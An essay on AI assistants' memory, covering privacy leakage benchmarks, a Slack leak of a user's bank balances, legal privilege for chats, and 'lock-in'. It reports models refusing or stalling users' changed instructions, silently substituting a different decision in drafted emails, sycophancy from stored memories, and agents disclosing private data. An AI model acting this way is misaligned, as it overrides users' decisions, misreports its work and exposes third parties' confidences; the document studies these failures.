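Under *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, information should flow by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it was shared. Nadia's asthma diagnosis can properly go to her doctor. Sending it to a bank that was considering her for a loan would break the norms, even if all her friends already knew about it.

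The theory explains why Nadia's permission isn't enough for the assistant to share the story of the divorce. The friend told her on the understanding that she would keep it to herself. It is less clear whether she broke that understanding by typing the story into a chat. Few people would mind if a friend wrote about them in a private diary, but many would mind if the friend told a colleague. The assistant is like the diary as long as nobody else learns what is in the chat, but it becomes like the colleague once it can repeat the story elsewhere.

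The friend would probably accept the first use of the story, because Nadia was asking how to help. Writing to the landlord would send the information to a new person for a different purpose. A reasonable default would let an assistant use information about someone else for the purpose the user had in mind, but not pass it to anyone new. The default needs exceptions, such as telling a paramedic about the friend's allergy. It also leaves some cases open, because people have had only a few years to form norms about assistants.

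### How often assistants break these norms

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with access to a user's memories respect contextual integrity. They invented ten users, each with about 147 personal details on subjects such as health, money, housing and relationships. They gave a model all of a user's details and asked it to write messages for more than 40 purposes, such as negotiating a lease or applying for a loan.

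The researchers had GPT-5 judge which details belonged in each message from the standpoint of three kinds of people, one very protective of their privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They kept only the judgments on which all three agreed. On average, a message needed about 7 details and should have left out about 84.

*Completeness* was the share of necessary details that the messages included. The *violation rate* was the share of details that a model revealed inappropriately at least once across all the purposes, with five attempts at each. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25.1% and completeness of 56.6%. Among the eight models, violation rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o, which also had the lowest completeness, to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. One message to a landlord about a lease mentioned the suspension of the user's nursing licence.

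These figures do not mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages were indiscreet, because a detail counts as leaked if it slips out even once. If p is the chance that any one message reveals it, and the messages are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each message has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one is about 4% over 40 messages and 18% over 200. GPT-5's measured rate rose similarly, from 0.1% after one purpose to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each. A daily user like Nadia can therefore expect even rare mistakes to happen eventually.

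In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on routine requests such as hotel bookings and company dinners. The memory contained signs of one sensitive fact, such as a health condition, a religion or money trouble. They counted a direct leak if the reply named the fact. To measure leaks by inference, they showed the request and the reply to another language model and gave it three guesses at the fact. The measure was how often it named the fact, minus how often it did so when the memory contained no sign of it.

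| Model | Named the fact, ordinary prompt | Named the fact, privacy prompt | Recipient could guess it, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The percentages show how often at least one of five replies leaked the fact. When instructed to protect privacy, three of the models almost never named the fact, but a language model could still often infer it from their replies. For example, an assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, which suggests diabetes, when it could just ask whether the room has a fridge. A busy hotel clerk might notice less than the language model did.

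The privacy instruction reduced task completeness by at most 2.3 percentage points. In the earlier test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, similar instructions made GPT-5 leave out necessary details along with private ones. The difference may come from the tasks, since a hotel booking requires far fewer personal details than a loan application.

An assistant may reveal more in a long conversation with another company's software, as Nadia's might with a letting agency's. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) adapted CIMemories to conversations between two agents and found up to three times as much leakage over six turns as over one. It tested only open-weight models, most of them small, so the increase might be different in the leading assistants. But commercial products do leak. In a small trial by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini, which could send email, disclosed stored details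 to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

Most of these tests concern the user's own information. *PrivacyBench* (2025) comes closer to the friend's case, because it includes secrets that only certain confidants may know. It measures leakage and *over-secrecy* (withholding a secret from someone entitled to hear it). An assistant that refused to discuss the divorce even with Nadia would be over-secretive. A simple privacy instruction reduced average leakage to 5.12%.

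### The bank balances posted to Slack

In a case that became public in October 2026, a personal agent used by Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, posted his bank balances under his name to an executive channel on his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent was Grok Bot, made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, reports that the message also itemised his spending, including septic tank drains for a home gym in a barn. When Mac complained, the agent accepted the blame and said it would delete the message if it was still up.

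Accounts of the leak's cause differ. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes it to agents sharing one cloud computer. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) attributes it to a mix-up between chat names.

On either account, the agent was careless with Mac's information but not disloyal to him. Neither the provider nor anyone else stood to gain from the post. The agent failed to distinguish Mac, who could see everything in his accounts, from his colleagues, who should have seen none of it. A ban on sponsorship would not have prevented this. The provider could become disloyal, however, if it knew about such a fault and kept encouraging people to connect their bank accounts because that was good for business.

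The remedy is to control what the model receives. The retrieval procedure r could take into account who will read the result, as well as the memory and the request. If r withheld Mac's balances whenever the agent was writing to Slack, the model could not reveal them. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes an audience boundary of this kind that does not depend on a particular model. Group channels are harder than private messages because the information must be suitable for every reader. *MuPPET* (2026) examines this problem in conversations with several parties.

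### Chats as evidence in court

*Confidentiality* is a duty not to reveal information, whereas *privilege* is a legal right to keep certain communications out of evidence. A provider can promise users confidentiality but can't create a privilege by promising one. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report on the growing number of Americans whose private chats have become public in court.

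Courts can also order a company to keep or hand over the chats of people who have nothing to do with a case. In the copyright suit that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. In November she ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The leading ruling on privilege is *United States v. Heppner*, from February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with securities fraud, used Claude to prepare his defence after hiring lawyers, and later gave his lawyers the results. The FBI seized the documents from his home. Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not cover them, because Claude is not a lawyer. The *work product* doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not cover them either, because his lawyers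 had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff also held that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to government authorities.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the result but object to the court's reasoning about the privacy policy. They point out that many cloud services have similar terms, and that lawyers store privileged files on them without losing the privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar also cite a 2024 appeals court ruling that Google's terms did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. The objection is persuasive, because few users read such policies and none can negotiate them.

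A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached a more protective result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where the plaintiff was representing herself and had used ChatGPT. The court described AI platforms as "tools, not persons", as quoted in Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, so using one did not disclose her work to an opponent. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that the ruling concerned only work product, not attorney-client privilege. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes a similarly protective ruling in a third case, *Morgan v. V2X*.

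The cases conflict less than they appear to, because Heppner had lawyers but used Claude without their direction, while the plaintiff in *Warner* was doing her own legal work. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent in other circumstances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that he left open whether the result would change with a tool that isn't publicly available.

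Letting an agent read a file can count as disclosing it. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes a ruling of 2 December 2026 against Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. Tillman had given OpenAI's Codex, linked to his ChatGPT account, access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge held that giving access was a form of submission, and that Tillman had broken a court order requiring written assurances about security and deletion before any submission. The ruling interprets one order, but anyone who connects an inbox to an assistant gives it access to what other people wrote in confidence.

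If US law applied to Nadia, these rulings would give her little protection, because she had not consulted a lawyer about her friend's divorce and was not preparing for a lawsuit. In a dispute over the divorce, the friend's husband could ask a court for Nadia's transcript.

### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman has called on lawmakers to create a privilege for conversations with AI like the one for conversations with lawyers. The main argument is that people now take the same private matters to an assistant that they would take to a lawyer or doctor, often because they can't afford one. Curl and Kshirsagar raise the related concern that, under *Heppner*, a client who uses an AI translator to talk to a lawyer might lose attorney-client privilege, while a client who can pay a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour keeps it.

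The argument against a privilege for chats with an assistant is that a lawyer's privilege comes with a licence, training and professional discipline, and none of these applies to an assistant. A broad privilege could also protect the provider by keeping chats out of evidence when someone sues it over harmful advice. OpenAI's position in court has been less protective of users. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in a privacy suit in August 2026, the company argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which it might disclose prompts to third parties.

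A narrower privilege would avoid most of these problems. It could belong to the user alone, so the provider could not use it in its own defence, and it could cover only requests for the kinds of help that are privileged when a professional gives them. Preventing the provider from reading or selling chats would also require a duty of confidentiality.

### When the store shows a plan to harm someone

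Suppose the friend's husband uses the same assistant. Over six weeks he asks how to find a person's new address, what time a particular office closes, and how long the police take to reach that street. None of these questions is alarming by itself, but together they are, and the assistant's store holds all of them. The assistant should refuse to help him further, because loyalty to a user doesn't include helping to hurt someone. It also shouldn't give him anything from Nadia's store about where the friend now lives. It is much harder to decide whether the provider should warn anyone.

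Professionals face the same choice. US rules differ between states, but in outline they are:

| | Lawyers | Doctors and therapists | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep secrets | Covers everything they learn in representing a client | Covers patients' health information, with required reports of matters such as child abuse | Depends mostly on the provider's policy and general privacy law |
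| Protection from courts | Strong, but not if the client uses the lawyer to commit a crime or fraud | Strong for psychotherapists in federal courts; varies for other doctors | No privilege of their own |
| Danger to others | The American Bar Association's model rules allow disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury | Federal rules allow disclosure to prevent a serious and imminent threat; many states require therapists to act | Mostly the provider's choice |

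The requirement on therapists goes back to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. A patient had told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a potential victim. Lawyers are usually allowed but not required to disclose such a threat, partly because an accused person needs at least one adviser who is not also a possible informant.

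The case for strict confidentiality is that people will hide dangerous thoughts if they expect to be reported. An assistant might persuade a man who wants to hurt his wife to call a crisis line, but only if he confides in it. Mistakes are also far more common when software monitors a whole population than when a therapist assesses one patient. Jarin and colleagues report that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. If one in a million were seriously planning violence, a detector that caught 99% of the real plans and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other users would find 891 of the 900 plans. It would also flag about 900,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

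Memory can make such mistakes more or less likely. It might show that a user who asks about poisons has been writing a crime novel for a year. It might also make unrelated questions look like a plan. The husband, for example, could have asked about the office because he wanted to deliver divorce papers.

The case for exceptions is that the potential victim has the most at stake but no part in the conversation. Lawyers and doctors don't promise absolute secrecy, so it would be odd for a company with fewer duties to promise it. False alarms are a strong reason not to report people to the police automatically, but they don't justify ignoring every threat. A provider's trained staff could review the most serious alerts and contact the police only about an imminent threat of grave physical harm. OpenAI described a policy much like this in August 2025. Employees would still read many innocent people's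 private chats under such a policy, so providers should limit review to a narrow category of chats and tell users about it in advance.

### When a work assistant learns of a resignation

Nadia's plan to resign does not endanger anyone, so her personal assistant does not owe her employer a warning. The assistant still should not lie for her. If her manager asks her to lead a project that runs until June, the assistant can help her write a noncommittal reply, but it should not write that she expects to be there in June.

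It could also reveal her plans by accident. Huang and colleagues mention PrivacyLens, an earlier test that checks for mistakes such as telling a manager about a job-search meeting. Indirect leaks would be harder to notice. If the assistant accepted every meeting in February and declined every one after 1 March, the manager could guess that she planned to leave.

Suppose her employer supplies the assistant, and she mentions her plan while asking how much unused holiday she could take before leaving. Her manager later asks the same system which members of the team are likely to leave. Managers do ask workplace software questions like this. Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* reports that Benioff uses Slackbot, an AI tool in Slack, to learn about problems and concerns in his company.

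The employer has a better claim against its own assistant than against Nadia's personal one, because it pays for the system and may be legally entitled to read what staff type into it. It also has an interest in planning for departures. But Nadia gave the information to work out her holiday, and her notice period already gives the employer time to replace her. The assistant should therefore decline to use individual employees' chats to answer the manager. It would have to decline for every employee, because refusing only when someone was planning to leave would reveal the plan. If Nadia instead asked it to copy the client list for her next employer, she would be harming the company, which could fairly expect the assistant to refuse and to alert its security staff.

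Curl and Kshirsagar cite a New Jersey ruling that an employee kept her attorney-client privilege when she emailed her lawyer from a personal account on a work computer, despite the employer's monitoring policy. That ruling doesn't help an employee who asks a company chatbot about holidays. US company lawyers have a custom that would help Nadia more. Before they interview staff, they explain that they represent the company, and that the company alone decides whether to keep the conversation private. A work assistant could give a similar warning when someone first uses it, and again when the conversation turns to leaving the job. Nadia could then ask her personal assistant about the holiday instead.

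## Past plans against present instructions

In February, Nadia tells her personal assistant to drop her plan to resign. The assistant's memory still contains the plan, months of complaints about her manager, her instruction to leave her employer out of job suggestions, and a scheduled task to draft her resignation letter on 1 March. The assistant has also noted that she avoids conflict, which could make her change of mind look like a loss of nerve. It will resist her new instruction if it gives these entries too much weight, but if it ignores them entirely, it may disregard something she wanted it to hold her to.

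### Why a plan binds the person who made it

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons why people decide some things in advance. Thinking takes time, so it helps to settle some questions early. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Once Nadia intends to leave in March, she can work out how much to save by then, and her sister can arrange to visit in April.

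A plan is of little use if its owner keeps reconsidering it. Bratman therefore holds that people normally don't reconsider their plans, although some new facts should make them do so. People have to think again if they learn that a plan is impossible, but not if they learn of another reason in its favour. Many cases fall in between, such as when someone who has decided to go to the theatre finds that the tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Thinking again might lead to a better evening, but it takes time and can upset other arrangements, so it is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs these drawbacks. Nobody can work this out every time, so people rely on habits, and Bratman considers it reasonable to keep to a plan out of a habit that serves the person well in the long run.

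The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called a similar way of thinking in ethics "superstitious rule-worship". If the only reason to have a habit is its good results, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would clearly have better results. Bratman avoids this objection by limiting his theory. He says people should reconsider a plan when it is obvious to them that changing course would be better, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgment.

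Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests that limit. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make them ill but not kill them. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason to drink, and a rational person who foresees this seems unable to form the intention. Edward McClennen argues that people should adopt a policy of carrying out such plans, because those who do will get the money. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking would only make the person ill.

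Other philosophers give plans less authority. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to act on if it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks Davidson overlooks the drawbacks of reconsidering and the benefits of coordination. In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) argues that they are not. If they were, people could give themselves a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it, an error that philosophers call *bootstrapping*. Broome thinks intentions only have to be consistent with one another. Nadia can't intend to resign while refusing to take the steps it requires, but she can restore consistency by giving up the plan.

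Bratman suggests that the designer of a planning machine could be stricter and build in whatever general habits of reconsideration work best overall, even if they sometimes keep the machine to an obviously worse plan. This wouldn't justify an assistant in being strict with Nadia, because the plan is hers, not the assistant's. The value of stability is a good reason for the assistant not to ask her every week whether she still wants to leave, but it is no reason to resist her once she has reconsidered.

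### When people bind their later selves

Sometimes people want others to ignore their future objections. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and orders them not to release him if he begs. *Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) defines a *Ulysses contract* as an arrangement in which one person gets another to agree to hold them to their earlier intentions and ignore any later attempt to withdraw permission.

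The main real examples come from psychiatry. *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry* describes agreements in which a person with a recurring illness consents in advance to admission or treatment that they may refuse during an episode. The agreement applies even if they would not then meet the legal test of being dangerous. People with bipolar disorder, for example, often take risks during manic episodes. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, whose researchers interviewed patients, relatives and professionals, social and financial damage often occurs before the law permits compulsory treatment, and patients later regret the damage.

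The usual objection is that the later refusal is also the patient's own. *Ulysses revisited* (2024) describes the debate as centred on whether a patient's earlier wishes or their preferences at the time of treatment should prevail. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* (2019) answers the objection by arguing that competence comes in degrees, so a patient may be competent enough to refuse treatment but less competent than when they signed. Franklin-Hall instead asks whether the earlier decision better expresses values that the person still holds. This test would support stopping a patient from giving away their savings during an episode if they still care about paying for their children's education, but not overruling someone whose values had really changed.

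Nadia isn't ill, and her instruction in February may express her values as well as her original plan did. She saved the plan in the store but never asked the assistant to hold her to it, so it isn't a Ulysses contract.

### Too much weight on the present or on the past

A sycophantic assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) names the opposite error *relational schema lock-in*, in which an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override the user's present instruction without permission. In psychology, a "relational schema" is a person's organised expectations about someone else and about how the two usually interact.

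Suppose Nadia says she is staying because her manager has promised her a promotion, and asks whether that is wise. A sycophantic assistant would congratulate her, even though she has nothing in writing. An assistant locked into her earlier plan would keep the resignation letter scheduled because she "avoids conflict". A good assistant would cancel the letter and advise her to get the promise in writing. It can do both because following an instruction doesn't require agreeing with the reasons for it.

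Memory can also make an assistant more sycophantic by bringing an old belief into a new conversation. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. When the user later asks a neutral question about this, the assistant may repeat the mistake because it is in memory. They call this *memory-induced sycophancy*. As in lock-in, the past has too much influence, but here it overrides evidence rather than an instruction.

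### How memory makes assistants more agreeable

Pulipaka and colleagues built PersistBench, a set of 500 test cases, each pairing a question with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 cases, some memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the researchers checked whether they intruded on the answer. An assistant would fail such a case if Nadia asked for help with a birthday toast and it added a line about leaving a bad job. In another 200, the question called for an objective answer, but the memories recorded the user's opinions or self-image. The last 100 checked whether models could still use helpful memories.

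The researchers tested 18 models. For intrusion and sycophancy, they collected three replies for each case and counted the case as a failure if any reply failed. The median failure rate was 53% for intrusion and 97.8% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best on both, at 4% and 59%, while three models failed every sycophancy case. If only one reply per case is counted, the medians fall to 28% and about 87%.

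Even the lower figures are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail. The evidence that the memories were responsible is better, because five models failed only about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average when the researchers removed the memories. The language model that judged the answers could still see the memories, so it may have mistaken some chance agreement for flattery. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched a human's about 78% of the time.

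People's own conversations can have a similar effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. They then gave several models either no history, the full conversation or a memory profile distilled from it, and asked for advice on personal conflicts. They measured how often each model failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Memory profiles raised that rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

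A summary may be worse than a full record because of what it leaves out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which users expressed mistaken views, then tested the models on related questions. They counted how often a model dropped a correct answer for the user's mistaken one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation, but 41.2% of the time when given notes from the memory product Mem0. In the researchers' analysis, the likely cause was the extraction step, which tended to keep the user's claim and discard the assistant's correction. On science questions the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

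When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Nadia would therefore do better to tell her assistant plainly that she no longer plans to resign than to let it infer this from her questions about promotion.

Providers could also retrieve fewer memories. In one of Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a filter that passed on only memories closely resembling the question cut intrusion from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. An assistant that used such a filter to keep out Nadia's old opinions would usually fail to use her rent limit too.

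### Six models and a change of mind

Yang's October 2026 study is the most direct test of lock-in. It began with 118 public reports in which users described assistants that drew on the past or interfered with what they wanted. In one report, a user asked a general-purpose assistant for one more image prompt, as a final attempt. The assistant pointed out that the user had already announced several "final" attempts, said the user was procrastinating and refused.

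To test this, Yang had six models each talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. In some runs the executive remained sure that this was right, in others the executive wavered, and in the rest the executive came to regret it. The executive then reversed direction without giving a reason. After the first two kinds of conversation, the executive asked for an email offering Alex the job back. After the third, the executive asked for an announcement that the company would hire someone from outside. Each model went through each kind of conversation 15 times, for a total of 270 runs.

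In a second scenario, a founder talked through the problems of listing a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board.

| Model | Delivered the text about Alex | Delivered texts with unrequested changes | Board email: correct / different decision / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
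| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

The history clearly made a difference. When Yang sent the requests about Alex as the first message of a new conversation, five of the models wrote the text all 130 times. Gemini was no longer available for this comparison, but it had withheld only one text when the conversation included a history.

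Claude failed to deliver the text 41 times. It refused outright in only 3 of those cases, and in the other 38 it asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would provide the text. Yang counted a text as delivered if the model objected but supplied it anyway, so the failures exclude cases where a model only voiced a concern. Still, a human assistant might reasonably ask one question before sending a letter that reversed ten rounds of discussion. Yang didn't test what the models would do if the executive explained the change.

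It is also unclear how much the models relied on a picture of the user. They had written their own side of each conversation, so some replies may have defended the model's earlier advice. Yang used two language models to check the 49 replies that stalled without refusing, and both classified 46 as citing something specific to the user, usually an earlier statement or commitment. This supports Yang's interpretation that the models relied on a picture of the user, but it doesn't rule out that some replies defended earlier advice.

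Unrequested changes appeared in 71 of the 197 delivered texts (36%). Most were apologies or conciliatory phrases, which many executives would accept in a letter offering someone their job back. The board emails are more worrying because only 9 of 90 responses carried out the founder's decision, and 36 contained an email that announced something else, such as a pause before listing the company later. A founder who skimmed the email could have told the board the wrong thing.

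When the executive in the first scenario asked the models for their opinions, 268 of 270 replies took a position based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 took one every time, although it had delivered every text. A model can therefore have a view of what the user ought to do without forcing it on them.

### What people did with the wrong letter

Yang then tested how such behaviour affects people. In an experiment with 360 US adults, each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. After the lead investor withdrew $6,000, all participants chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had written the assistant's replies in advance and randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions.

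| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent a letter that cancelled | Finally preferred to suspend the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's own reasons | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned it without citing them | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
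| Openly opposed it | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

Of the 60 people who received the substituted letter, 45 (75%) sent it. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision or change their mind than did people whose assistant had obeyed. When the assistant resisted, participants at least knew that it disagreed, and every letter they sent afterward carried out the cancellation.

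After sending the letter, 34 of the 45 said they wanted to suspend the investment and 11 still wanted to cancel it, so the 75% isn't the share who acted against their wishes. Because Yang asked only then, the 34 might have changed their minds beforehand, accepted the new wording when they saw it, or adjusted their preference to fit what they had done. Many participants also had little attachment to the original decision, since 43.3% of those whose assistant obeyed ended up preferring suspension. People would probably read a letter about their own money more carefully.

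Yang worked alone, used scripted scenarios, and relied on language models to classify most of the replies. The two judges of the delivered texts disagreed on 30 of 197, and Yang decided those cases. Most of the models tested now have successors, so the ranking in the first table may no longer hold. The histories came from single long conversations, so the study doesn't show whether a memory store built up over fourteen months would have the same effect.

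### Updating everything that depended on the plan

Even an assistant that follows Nadia's instruction may do so incompletely, because other entries in its memory depend on the plan. Any advice to sign a lease in February, for example, assumed that she would have no payslips after March. If she stays in her job, that reason to hurry disappears, but no one has told the assistant to withdraw the advice. *PACMI* (2026) tests memory systems on chains like this, in which a decision relies on one memory that depends on another.

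*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which later news makes an old memory out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, then asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave suitable answers 55.2% of the time. In the simpler scenarios, where both remarks were about the same fact, it recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly. When the question assumed the old situation still held, it corrected the user only 30% of the time.

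Adding a new entry beside the old one may not be enough. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only a user's updated preference, but 26% when Mem0 also retrieved the old one. Chao and colleagues had more success with a system that identifies which older entries new information affects and marks them as out of date. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Nadia's assistant could similarly keep the resignation plan as part of her history but stop using it as a guide to what she wants.

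### Three rules for Nadia's assistant

**Obeying the latest instruction** works well when Nadia drops her plan in February. It is her job and her plan, so she doesn't owe the assistant an explanation. But suppose she had kept the plan and, late one night after a quarrel with her manager, told the assistant to send the resignation immediately. Under this rule, the assistant would send a letter she might be unable to take back. The rule also doesn't help when her latest remark isn't clearly an instruction. "I can't face leaving" could mean she has changed her mind, or only that she has had a bad day.

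The rule also fails if Nadia prepared for this moment. She might have told the assistant in November that she would probably lose her nerve, and asked it to first show her a list of her reasons for leaving if she tried to drop the plan. An assistant that followed only her latest instruction would ignore a condition she had every right to set.

The assistant could ask one question and then obey the answer, which would deal with both the midnight letter and the ambiguous remark. But asking about everything would be tiresome, and in an emergency it could do harm. If Nadia notices that an email going out in ten seconds is addressed to the wrong person and tells the assistant to stop it, the assistant should do so without discussion.

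Even a polite question can affect what people do. In Yang's experiment, 60.7% of participants sent a letter when the assistant first asked whether they wanted to hear its view, compared with 88.3% when it wrote the letter without asking. Some may have welcomed the chance to reconsider, but others may have been discouraged. The wording matters too. An assistant that reminded Nadia how often she backs down would be steering her, whereas asking "Shall I also cancel the letter on 1 March?" would not put the same pressure on her.

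Asking once for confirmation is too weak a safeguard for people who know that they will answer badly. A man with a gambling problem might tell his assistant never to help him place a bet, whatever he says later. If he then asks for help with a bet and the assistant asks whether he is sure, he will say yes.

**Holding a user to rules she expressly set** would help the gambler, and it worked for a programmer in one of the reports Yang collected. The programmer wanted to learn and had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The refusal wasn't lock-in, because the programmer had authorised it.

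The rule fails when something happens that its author didn't foresee. Suppose Nadia told the assistant in November not to let her back out of resigning, whatever she said later. In January her father falls ill, and she needs her salary to pay for his care. Her November instruction still applies as worded, but her new one expresses her values better, so the old rule has no authority under Franklin-Hall's test. A psychiatrist who knows a patient may be able to make that judgment. An assistant would have to make it largely from the store, which contains far more about why she wanted to leave than about why she now wants to stay.

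Extraction could also create a rule the user never made. If Nadia says "Remind me why I wanted this", extraction might record that she wants the assistant to hold her to her plan. The assistant should therefore enforce a rule only if the store contains it in her own words.

The harm from a mistake depends on how the assistant enforces the rule. If it refuses to write code or place a bet, the user can still do either without it. If it sent Nadia's resignation against her wishes, she could lose her job. An assistant can therefore reasonably honour a user's own rule by withholding its help, or by waiting a day before it lets the user cancel the rule, but it should not treat an old rule as permission to act against a present instruction.

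By default, the assistant should follow the user's latest instruction. It should ask first when the action is hard to undo or the meaning is unclear, and make a limited exception for rules the user has set. In February, Nadia has set no such rule, and she can easily revive her plan if she regrets dropping it. The assistant should cancel the letter at once, tell her it has done so, and ask whether she now wants to hear about vacancies at her own company. If it only postponed the letter but told her the plan was gone, it would make the same kind of substitution as the models that turned the founder's decision into a pause.

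This combination still fails some people. A man in his first manic episode, who has never had reason to make a Ulysses contract, might tell his assistant to put all his savings into a friend's business. The assistant would ask once, he would confirm, and it would help him. It could protect him if it were allowed to refuse out-of-character requests, but then it could also refuse a cautious person who had thought for months about taking a risk without telling the assistant.

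## Influence and manipulation through what is remembered

An assistant influences Nadia whenever it reminds her why she wanted to leave her job or asks whether she is sure, and it could hardly help her without doing so. But some kinds of influence would be wrong, mainly manipulation, which is easier for anyone who knows her plans, limits and weak points.

### What makes influence manipulative

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. The assistant persuades Nadia when it points out that a flat is dry and close to her work. Coercion differs from manipulation because its victims know what is happening to them. It removes their acceptable alternatives, as when a company threatens to delete someone's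 plans unless they renew a subscription. Honest error isn't manipulation either. If the assistant misreads a listing and recommends a damp flat, it misleads Nadia, but nobody chose the mistake for its effect on her.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Suppose Nadia's store shows that she avoids conflict and agrees to things more easily late at night. If the assistant waits until 11 p.m. to mention the letting agency's flat, and describes bargaining with other landlords as a confrontation, it manipulates her by this definition, even if every sentence is true.

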